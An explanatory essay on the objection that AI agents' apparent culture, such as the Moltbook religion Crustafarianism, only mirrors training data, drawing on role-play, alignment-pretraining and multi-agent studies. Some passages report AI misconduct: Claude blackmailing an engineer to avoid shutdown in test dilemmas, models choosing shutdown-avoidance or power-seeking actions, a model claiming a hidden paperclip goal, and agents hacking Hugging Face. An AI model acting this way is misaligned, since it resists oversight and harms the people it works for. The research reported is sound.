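# The objection that AI culture only mirrors its training data

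## The claim that AI agents have a culture, and the objection

AI agents are programs that use a language model to act over many steps with little supervision. In groups where they can write to one another, agents have produced what look like religions, customs, slang and group loyalties. The mirror objection is that this apparent culture is human culture, recombined from training data and elicited by prompts, and that the agents formed none of it themselves.

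The best-known case is Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion. It appeared on Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, within days of the forum's opening at the end of January 2026. An X user called rk gave an agent access to the site before going to sleep. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, rk wrote, "i woke up to 43 prophets". By rk's account, the agent had designed the faith, written its theology and built its website overnight. An agent named RenBot took the title "The Shellbreaker" and described the religion as "a practical myth" for "agents who refuse to die by truncation", according to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*. The religion had five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses. According to the church's website, it eventually had 1,061 adherents. The tenets include "memory is sacred" (record everything) and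 "the shell is mutable" (change is good), as explained in RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026).

On one reading, the agents founded a religion of their own. Their scripture deals with a problem particular to agents: a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and loses the rest. In the origin story, an agent lives in "one brittle shell", the shell cracks, and the agent learns to shed what is stale and keep what is true. On the other reading, the agents wrote what anyone would expect a forum of robots to write. The lobster imagery came from OpenClaw, the lobster-themed assistant software that most of them ran on. The Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* reports that the doctrine follows the structure of the first chapter of Genesis. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*,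 called the forum "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want".

### What an agent is

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of mostly human writing, such as books, news, code and forum threads. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model therefore learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves as an assistant or agent, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that score well and weakens the others.

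The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. Besides a user's question, it can include standing instructions, a file describing a personality, and messages from other agents.

An engineer turns a model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness calls the model repeatedly, assembles each prompt, runs the tools the model requests and feeds back the results. The model on its own carries nothing over from one call to the next. An agent's memory usually consists of notes that the harness saves and puts back into later prompts. The literary scholar Ted Underwood compares such agents to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has to write things down to remember them and sometimes forgets to.

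### Culture, convention and value

Culture here means behaviour, beliefs or customs that spread and persist in a group because its members learn them from one another. Suppose a thousand copies of one model all greet strangers in the same odd way, and each copy would have done so alone. The greeting then reflects a shared prior, meaning a disposition the agents had before any contact with one another, rather than a custom. To an outside observer, a shared prior can look exactly like a custom.

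Some researchers use the word differently. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) defines *machine culture* as regularities in a model's output that come from its training and deployment, and explicitly excludes internalised beliefs and values. By that definition, a single model that had never interacted with another could have a machine culture. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, draw on the anthropologist Dan Sperber's idea that culture survives by continual reconstruction, as people take in an idea, reinterpret it and pass on their own version. They gave three agents with no memory of their own a shared text store whose entries decayed and vanished after about 16 rounds, then looked for names and coined words that lasted longer. This is much closer to culture as learning from one another, although a word might also last because each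 fresh agent tends to coin it again.

A convention is a shared way of doing something where another way would have served as well, like driving on the left. A value is a lasting preference that guides choices across different situations, even when that means giving something up. A group can have many conventions without any member caring about them. If the agents on Moltbook get into the habit of opening their posts with "memory is sacred", that is a convention. It would be evidence of a value if one of those agents, while working on its owner's code, kept an old log that it could have deleted and accepted a worse result. The press accounts of Crustafarianism describe posts, verses and a website, which are relevant to whether the agents have conventions but hardly at all to whether they have values.

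Role-play means producing what a described character would say or do, whether or not the disposition lasts beyond that description. In one example, Marks, Lindsey and Olah asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and began its reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model then gave its goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this. Making paperclips is the standard goal of the runaway AI in stories about AI takeover, and the model was apparently playing that character.

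The fact that an agent is role-playing does not rule out its having values. Marks and colleagues describe the helpful assistant people talk to every day as also a character, refined by post-training, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. So a critic who shows that an agent is playing a part still has to show that the agent stops playing it when the situation changes.

Emergence means a group-wide pattern that arises from local interactions with no central direction. It is a weaker notion than culture. For example, a flock of birds has an emergent shape that no bird learned from another.

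### Who claims that agents have a culture

News outlets claimed that AI agents had a culture within a week of Moltbook's opening, often without qualification. A report carried by Michigan Public (2026) stated that "some AI bots have formed a new religion", and cited the view of the site's founder, Matt Schlicht, that the agents were creating a civilization. Fortune (2026) listed the religion among the things on the site that had alarmed people, under a heading saying that Skynet had not arrived. Koetsier made the claim in the headline of *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism, On An Agent-Only Social Network*, but allowed in the text that the whole thing might be "recursive internet sludge moving at machine speed".

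By autumn, discussion of AI culture had turned to security, after a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July. In TIME, *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (Pillay, 2026) presented AI cultures as a new risk that researchers were confronting. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) went further, arguing that OpenAI's agents went through the same steps as human tribes, but in days. Morris distinguishes a swarm, whose members only react to their neighbours, from a tribe, whose members build up common knowledge. He says human tribes first acquired norms by imitating peers, then ideals by emulating people with prestige, and then institutions by preserving the ways of the past.

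That likeness is weaker evidence than Morris thinks. Agents trained on extensive descriptions of how human groups form would probably go through the same steps, as the mirror objection predicts.

The academic version of the claim is more careful. Jones and Hauert told their agents little more than to be curious and creative and to play, and report that the groups reliably divided up roles, built imaginary worlds and made myths. They also grant that an agent can draw only on the priors from its training and the text in its current context. A defender of the mirror objection would agree with that, but would disagree with them about where the pattern in the output comes from.

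### Four possible sources

Pretraining text is the obvious candidate for the source of the agents' culture, since it contains scripture, manifestos, fan fiction about robots and a huge amount of forum discussion. Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that Reddit is one of the main sources of training data, so a model placed in a Reddit-like forum ought to be unusually good at sounding like a Redditor.

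A second source is the people who run the agents and write their prompts. Owners can give an agent a personality, tell it what to post about, or hand it finished text. Cobus Greyling, of the software firm Kore.ai, says that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction" (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier 2026, *On Moltbook*). Alexander thought the range was wider, from "post about whatever you want" to verbatim dictation, and noted that comments arrived too fast for people to have written them all. Later studies of the site have tried to measure the human share.

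The claim that AI agents have a culture requires that some of their behavior come from interaction. One agent posts, others read the post and respond, and something spreads or becomes established that no agent would have produced alone. Both sides tend to overlook that messages from other agents reach a model as part of its prompt. If "elicited by prompts" covered those messages, the mirror objection would be true by definition, since nearly everything an agent does in a group is a response to text. The objection is therefore only meaningful if "prompts" refers to the ones people wrote.

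Agents' habits could come from pretraining text and people, as the mirror objection holds, from interaction among agents, as the culture claim holds, or from post-training, which fits neither account well. A habit produced by reinforcement learning is not simply repeated human culture, because it came from the developer's scoring and may never have existed in any human community. But the agents did not learn it from one another either. Post-training can also produce shared habits that look like customs, because most agents on Moltbook ran on the same family of models and so arrived with the same trained habits. Alexander mentions that two copies of Claude, left to talk without a set topic, drift into discussing cosmic bliss. If many pairs do this without contact between the pairs, their similarity does not come from a shared tradition.

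How much post-training adds is an open question even for the people who do it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of work by Marks and colleagues, describes post-training as refining a character that pretraining already made available. It leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, beyond producing plausible text. Developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, and Anthropic expected that to continue, so an answer that held for older models may not hold for newer ones.

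### The objection as an argument

Behind the mirror objection stands a general view of what these models are. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places them in a line with writing, print and film, as means by which people learn from the experience of other people. If that is right, it would be as odd to credit a model with a culture as to credit a library with one. Applied to Crustafarianism, the objection runs roughly as follows:

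1. Pretraining text contains religions, founding myths, forum in-jokes and many stories in which machines form a society.
2. A model that has learned from such text can produce any of these when its prompt describes a fitting scene.
3. People built the scene, a forum for AI agents running lobster-themed software, and people set up the agents that joined it.
4. So posts about a lobster religion would have appeared even if no agent had learned anything from another, and even if none had any values of its own.
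5. An observation that was to be expected either way is no evidence that the agents formed a culture or hold values.
6. Therefore the apparent culture is human culture recombined, and the agents formed none of it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps. Step 4 is an empirical claim about what would have happened without contact between the agents, which an experimenter can test by running the same agents alone. Step 5 applies the ordinary rule of evidence that posts support the culture hypothesis only to the extent that they are more probable if it is true than if it is false.

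Step 6 claims that there is no AI culture, but this doesn't follow from step 5, which only removes a reason to believe in one. The critic needs another premise, perhaps that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, or that interaction has added nothing in the cases people have examined. Step 5 also treats culture and values together, although a group could easily pass conventions among its members without any of them valuing anything. The argument also leaves out post-training.

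The objection has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest is that interaction contributes nothing, and that the same agents with the same instructions would have written the same things in isolation. This version is easy to test and refute, since one clean case of a group settling on something its members do not produce alone would be enough.

A more moderate critic says that the content is inherited and only its arrangement comes from interaction. Myths, tenets and the outline of Genesis were all in the training data, but which agents took up which myth, and which of the several faiths on Moltbook drew a following, may have depended on which agents happened to post first. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of early chance events as well as the starting conditions. Someone who believes in AI culture could accept all of this and still disagree with the critic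 about whether a new arrangement of old material counts as a new culture.

The most cautious form of the objection is only that when agents converge on a norm, an outside observer cannot tell whether it arose between them or each agent retrieved it from what it learned in pretraining. Van Duijn and colleagues describe "a thin line between emergence and retrieval" and apply the point to Project Sid, an experiment that placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took up trades, followed collective rules such as taxation, and passed religious ideas from one settlement to another. Nobody had scripted these behaviors, but human writing describes all of them in abundance.

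This cautious claim does not support step 6, because an observer who cannot tell retrieval from emergence cannot conclude that it was retrieval. We might still learn more by changing the set-up. For that reason, the experiments in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) use agents with almost no priors instead of language models. The agents signal to one another through a specially designed channel, so that any structure in their signals can be traced to the task.

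## The case that training data explains it

The mirror objection depends on the claim that agents on Moltbook would have posted about a lobster religion even if none of them had learned anything from another. The best reason to believe this is the way developers train language models.

### What pretraining rewards

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token:

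P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

During pretraining, the developer adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the training text as closely as possible. The usual measure of misfit adds up −log P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ) over every position in the text. A token that the model gave a 50% chance adds about 0.7, and one that it gave a 1% chance adds about 4.6. The total is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continued that sort of text with each token. The formula has no term for truth, originality or sincerity, so a false sentence that people often write gets a higher probability than a true one that nobody writes.

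To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as predicting which tokens are likely to come next if the text so far comes from the same source as the public text of the internet. Suppose the text so far describes the model as an agent on a social network for AI agents. Pretraining text has few real examples of such a place but plenty of stories about machines that become conscious, band together and find a purpose. The most likely continuation is therefore something that people have imagined machines saying.

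### How a thread settles into a genre

One way to picture the effect of a prompt is to treat the model as averaging over kinds of text, or genres:

P(next | context) = Σ P(genre | context) × P(next | context, genre)

A real model contains no explicit list of genres, but the formula helps to explain how a thread could reinforce its own genre. Suppose an opening post about lost memory is equally likely to begin a technical help thread or a story about robots awakening. An agent replies with a line about shedding its shell, which is nine times as likely in the story as in the help thread. By Bayes' rule, the odds are now nine to one in favour of the story. The next agent reads both posts and will probably add a similar line. If that line favours the story as strongly as the first, the odds rise to 81 to one. Each agent has made the genre clearer to the next by continuing the text in front of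 it, without persuading any other agent of anything.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this inside three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, recorded its internal activity, and looked for the main direction in which the characters differed. Consultants, reviewers and the models' default assistant character were at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. Then they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model playing the user. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI self-awareness moved them far from it.

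The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the model's next reply would fall (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect) but a poor predictor of how far the model would move from its previous reply (R² of 0.10). A model's character at any moment thus depended mostly on the message it had just read, although that message itself reflected the earlier conversation. On a forum for agents, a model has usually just read another agent's post, and many posts on Moltbook were about what it is like to be an AI.

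Lu and colleagues also artificially pushed the models' internal activity away from the assistant end. Two of the three models switched to mystical, poetic prose when pushed far enough. The third, Qwen, was playing a debugger and, when asked for its name, called itself C-17 and added, "I'm a coder, and I pray to the god of the code". No other agent was involved. In models that had been through pretraining only, a push towards the assistant made talk of a spiritual or religious purpose significantly rarer. So a religious manner seems to be available in these models before any post-training, at some distance from the assistant character. This fits the mirror objection very well, though an artificial push is a stronger intervention than a forum post, and one model's mention of prayer is much less than a set of tenets shared by many accounts.

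### One author, many speakers

A model that learns to predict novels, plays and forum threads learns to write every speaker's part. Such a model could therefore have written a whole Moltbook thread by itself, including the prophets, converts and heretics.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) gives this argument a mathematical form by comparing two procedures. In the first, copies of a model take turns, each with its own instructions. In the second, a single copy continues one conversation and receives the instructions of whichever agent is due to speak. If b is the model, pᵢ the instructions for agent i and h the conversation so far, the next message is a draw from b(· | pᵢ, h) in both cases. By induction, the two procedures produce any given transcript with the same probability.

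The proof assumes that all the agents run on the same model, that the choice of the next speaker depends only on the visible history and tool results, that tools behave predictably, and that any randomness is shared. In the researchers' tests on practical tasks, a single copy of GPT-4o mini mostly did as well as the group. It solved 92.1% of one set of coding problems, against 91.6% for separate agents using the same workflow. With a different workflow, it scored 68.4 on a question-answering test, against 72.1 for separate agents.

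So we can't tell how many minds are behind a thread by counting the names in it. A believer and a heretic who argue for forty posts may disagree only as two characters in the same novel do.

The agents on Moltbook don't meet the assumptions very well. They have persona files and notes that other agents cannot see, and some run on different models. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found that private information matters. Models did better in simulations where one model wrote every speaker, and struggled when each agent knew only its own part. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on generating dialogues, shows formally that separate roles can reproduce anything a single pass with one fixed setting can produce, since they can all use that setting, but the reverse need not hold.

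A more basic problem with the single-author argument against AI culture is that it counts against there being several minds but doesn't rule out that earlier messages shaped later ones. In the single-copy procedure, the fortieth message still depends on the 39 before it. If an early joke about lobsters changed the rest of the thread, it did so whether one copy of the model was running or forty. Testing the mirror objection requires a comparison with agents that never see the earlier posts.

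### The role-play account and later tests of it

In May 2023, a few months after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users and claimed to be in love with one of them, Shanahan and colleagues attributed such episodes to the stories in the training text. The love triangle is a familiar plot, so a suitable conversation will lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover. Stories about an AI that attacks humans to protect itself are equally familiar. They compared the chatbot to an improviser who starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the scene goes on.

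Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. When asked to think of an object, a chatbot of that time did not pick one. It gave answers that were consistent with one another, and if the player had it generate the final answer again, it would sometimes name a different object that fitted just as well. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that there was no authentic voice beneath the character, and that it was "role-play all the way down".

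Later research supports much of this. In the one model where Lu and colleagues could compare the two stages of training, the main differences among characters were nearly identical before and after post-training, which suggests that pretraining had already produced the characters. Anthropic's work on *persona vectors* identified patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the Bing explanation. It examines why Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its explanation is that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in such a story. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more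 often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a gap in safety training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave well. That training consisted mostly of chat and hardly covered tool use. If they are right, we should expect the same thing on a forum for agents, unless developers have trained their models to interact with other agents.

But "all the way down" now looks too strong. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing models before reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues found that post-training gives a model a default character that persists through ordinary work, though some conversations dislodge it. The name effect in Claude also suggests this, since it would not exist if post-training had left no particular character behind. And as Shanahan and colleagues noted, the twenty-questions example depends on the chatbot having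 nowhere to write the object down, whereas an agent with a memory file has somewhere to write. If it notes on Monday that it belongs to the Church of Molt, it will read that note on Tuesday and act accordingly. A critic can call the note more prompt text, though the agent wrote that text itself.

### A technology for passing on what people have made

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reach a similar conclusion from the social sciences. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares a model's output to a market price or a gross domestic product figure. Each condenses the decisions of many people into something usable but loses most of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. People find it hard to think about such systems without imagining somebody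 inside, and Farrell and colleagues place chatbots in a line of fictional figures that includes Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

The comparison rests on a distinction between imitation and innovation. Cultural technologies transmit beliefs and values, but individual people have to come up with them, by acting in a changing world, revising their picture of it and setting new goals. According to the article, imitation would be pointless without innovation. On this view, agents passed Crustafarianism along but no one founded it, unless we count the people who wrote Genesis and robot fiction.

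The claim that AI systems were very far from these human capacities dates from March 2025 and concerned the models of the time. It is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the comparison with print or prices. The article even proposes building "society-like" groups of models that hold different perspectives, debate and produce hybrid ones. If that can work, interaction among models can produce something that none of them supplied alone, and culture could also change within a cultural technology.

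### Changing the stories in the training text

Everything so far makes it plausible that stories about AI shape how AI behaves, but testing this requires changing the stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, in which the AIs behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

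The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining power. Only some of the scenarios resembled those in the synthetic documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
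|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both hard to tell from guessing. The effect of the bad examples also disappeared in scenarios the documents did not cover. The other two results are much stronger. Removing talk of AI cut misaligned choices by just under a third in the first set of scenarios and by almost half in the second, and adding good examples nearly eliminated them in both.

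All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If so, the final model's behaviour does not simply mirror the text it was trained on.

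The models were small, each version was trained only once, and the post-training did not include the kinds of reinforcement learning now common at leading companies. Kutasov and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in Claude models. They trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the character it intends Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

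Training a model on a description of a behaviour can change how it acts. Anthropic recounts a simpler case, in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

This is the best evidence for the mirror objection, because Tice and colleagues changed what the models read about AI and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could. It shows that text about AI characters gives a model dispositions that carry over to new situations. But each model answered alone, so the experiments test the dispositions an agent would bring to a group and not what happens once it joins.

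### Different models, similar answers

If training explains the apparent culture, then models that have never been in contact should produce much the same things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity, with identical texts scoring 1. Among the 25 models they discuss in detail, different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues could not establish why the answers were similar, but they mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes.

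Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are less impressive than they look. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity still needs explaining. But without a matching set of human answers, we can't tell how much of it is peculiar to models.

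Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Human writers often make the same comparison, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. They also found that changing the prompt alone made answers more varied.

On Moltbook, a hundred agents writing "memory is sacred" may each have arrived at the phrase independently because of their training. Mixing models from different companies does not solve the problem, because their priors overlap. Watching agents converge while they talk does not help much either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a simulation in which models with memories and assigned identities conversed with no task or reward, and reports that what they said converged in meaning. This could happen because the models drifted back to common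 habits or because they copied one another.

Similar priors explain similarities between groups of agents much better than differences. If everything came from what the models share, two forums with the same software and instructions should develop roughly the same religion. If they regularly developed different ones, the critic would have to attribute the difference to chance or to something that happened between the agents.

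### What a source for the content leaves open

The training objective fixes the probability of each continuation given the text so far, but on a forum much of that text is what other agents happened to post, so explaining a thread also requires looking at those posts. Similarly, every word of a jury's verdict was already in the dictionary, but to explain why the jury convicted, we have to look at what the jurors heard and told one another. In the example of the post about lost memory, a reply with a bug fix would have pushed the thread towards technical help, even with the same models and prompts.

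A critic can reply that this is only luck and doesn't amount to a culture. That seems right for a single thread, but it is less convincing if thousands of agents later read the thread and adopt what they find. Critics have a stronger argument when they say that a result is poor evidence of emergence if a model could have reproduced it from its training. Barrie and Törnberg argue this about experiments in which agents agree on a name.

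Post-training is a separate problem for the argument, because the next-token formula describes only pretraining. Farrell and colleagues count reinforcement learning as human influence because people rate the outputs. That is reasonable where people do the rating, but less so where a program checks whether code runs. Anthropic, which favours the view that post-training mostly selects among characters learned in pretraining, grants that some of a model's internal representations do not come from pretraining. It adds that researchers may find the representations that do come from pretraining easier to interpret, which would make the evidence for that view look stronger than it is.

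Language models wrote some of the text in these experiments, including nearly 15 million documents for Tice and colleagues and the stories about admirable AIs for Kutasov and colleagues. One could call this text an indirect product of human culture, since the models had learned from people. But the developers chose what the documents should teach, and some of what they want to teach is rare in human writing. For example, Anthropic lists being comfortable without lasting memory among the traits that seldom appear in fiction. An agent with that trait would be unlikely to join a church that holds memory sacred. Its attitude would come from training data, as the critic says, but a company would have commissioned that data because human culture did not supply enough of it.

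## The case that interaction adds something new

Researchers who think interaction matters can accept most of the objection. They agree that the myths, the jokes and the idea of a convention come from human writing. They claim that training determines what a model can write, but that how a group of models behaves also depends on how its members respond to one another.

Suppose several agents share a code repository and need a label for unfinished work. Their training data contains "TODO", "WIP" and "draft", along with many descriptions of teams agreeing on such labels. Knowing how conventions form does not determine which label the group will adopt. If the agents only slightly prefer one label, the group may adopt whichever label the first agent happened to use. This argument fails if the preference is strong, because every group would then pick the same label, as would an agent working alone.

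Another argument is that interaction gives agents new things to read. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in a shared world as becoming part of every other agent's environment. As the agents reply to one another, their prompts fill up with names, rules and references that appear nowhere in the training corpus. Suppose a long thread has 20 points at which two replies were about equally likely. The training then makes more than a million different threads (2²⁰) about equally likely, so it can't explain why the agents produced this one. But the same would be true of a single model writing alone, so anyone making this argument still has to show that what one agent wrote changed what the others did later.

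Groups of agents also change as owners drop agents that do badly and copy the set-ups of those that do well. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that such a population meets the standard conditions for evolution: agents vary, they pass habits on, and some habits spread better than others. Even if every habit in the group comes from training, a rare one can take over. For example, if 5% of agents start with a habit and agents with that habit leave 20% more copies per round than the rest, about 83% of agents will have it after 25 rounds.

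### Agents that never read human text

Agents with no human text to copy offer the simplest way to show that interaction can produce conventions. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes a 1995 simulation by the computer scientist Luc Steels, in which agents on a grid had to develop words for identifying one another. Words that led to successful communication gained strength and spread until the agents shared a vocabulary. Steels called this self-organisation, a process in which small chance fluctuations amplify themselves.

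*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a larger version that ran in public from 1999. Agents looked through movable cameras at geometric shapes on a whiteboard and played guessing games in which one agent named a shape and another tried to identify it. The population was meant to build up shared concepts as well as shared words. This version is a less clean test than the simulation, because visitors could teach the agents new words over the internet.

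In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to forage in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished them for it. They did better still when the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, because the pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcing and obeying rules in general. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found the benefit in the middle stages of learning.

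None of these agents had been trained on dictionaries or religious food laws, so they can't have been reproducing them. Interaction between suitable agents can therefore be enough to establish a shared word or a habit of punishment. But Steels wrote the rules of the games, and Köster and colleagues decided which berries would be taboo, so the agents in that study learned to enforce norms they hadn't chosen.

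The results don't carry over directly to language models. An agent with no prior can get words only through interaction, whereas a language model starts with a huge stock of words, norms and stories. Learning also changed the foraging agents themselves, while the model inside a language-model agent usually stays fixed and only the agent's notes, prompts and surroundings change. We need experiments on groups of language models to find out whether interaction does anything in them.

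### What spreads when agents copy the winners

Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game, a standard set-up for studying cooperation among strangers, with models from 2024. Twelve agents each start with ten units. In every round they form pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, may give up any part of its units. The recipient gets double that amount. The group gets richest if everyone gives generously, but each agent does best by keeping its units while others give. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. The donor sees what share the recipient gave away last time, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

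After 12 rounds, the top half of the agents, ranked by units, survive. Six new agents join, read the survivors' strategies as advice and adapt them into their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models. All the agents in a run used the same model.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups showed no reliable improvement. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. A first-generation Claude agent planned to start by donating 40%. A tenth-generation Claude agent planned to start at 62% and give less to anyone who had been stingy, while a tenth-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start at 6%.

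A defender of the mirror objection will attribute all this to the models' dispositions. Groups built from different models behaved differently, as we should expect if training decided the outcome. The donor game is also well known, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that a game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. The contrast between different companies' models is therefore poor evidence that interaction adds something new.

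The differences among runs of the same model are better evidence. Three of the five Claude groups became cooperative and two did not, although the model and the instructions were the same. In the first generation, the cooperative groups gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, and the other two gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that groups below some threshold of initial generosity inevitably end up in mutual defection. That would be path dependence, but five runs are very few. Even if early generosity had no effect, the three cooperative groups would be the three that started out most generous one time in ten by chance. What agents knew about one another also mattered. Cooperation in the Claude groups grew less when donors saw only one round of history instead of three.

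A more serious problem is that a model may tend to make advice a little more generous whenever it rewrites it. Donations would then rise every generation even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors they had learned from, and that new GPT-4o agents often gave less. They had no comparison group without selection, so they could not separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting.

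*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a group in a different experiment. In each run, 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their standing instructions. Each earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units. In another, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's instructions by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral condition, there was no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each condition ten times.

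| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote the instructions had information about how the market paid. Even so, instructions in the token market came to include lines like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

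Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition. With only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market with fines, so some of that market's improvement may have come from the way Claude rewrites instructions. The token market is much stronger evidence for selection, because accuracy and length both fell there, while rewriting alone, if it had any effect, raised them. This is hard to explain if the agents only expressed the model's own tendencies.

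Critics can still fairly reply that the silent calculator is a stock character and that people set the prices. The bigger limitation is that the agents never exchanged messages, because Pilgrim and colleagues excluded communication to rule out strategy and collusion. Their experiment shows that selection can move a population away from its model's usual behaviour, but it doesn't show agents learning from one another.

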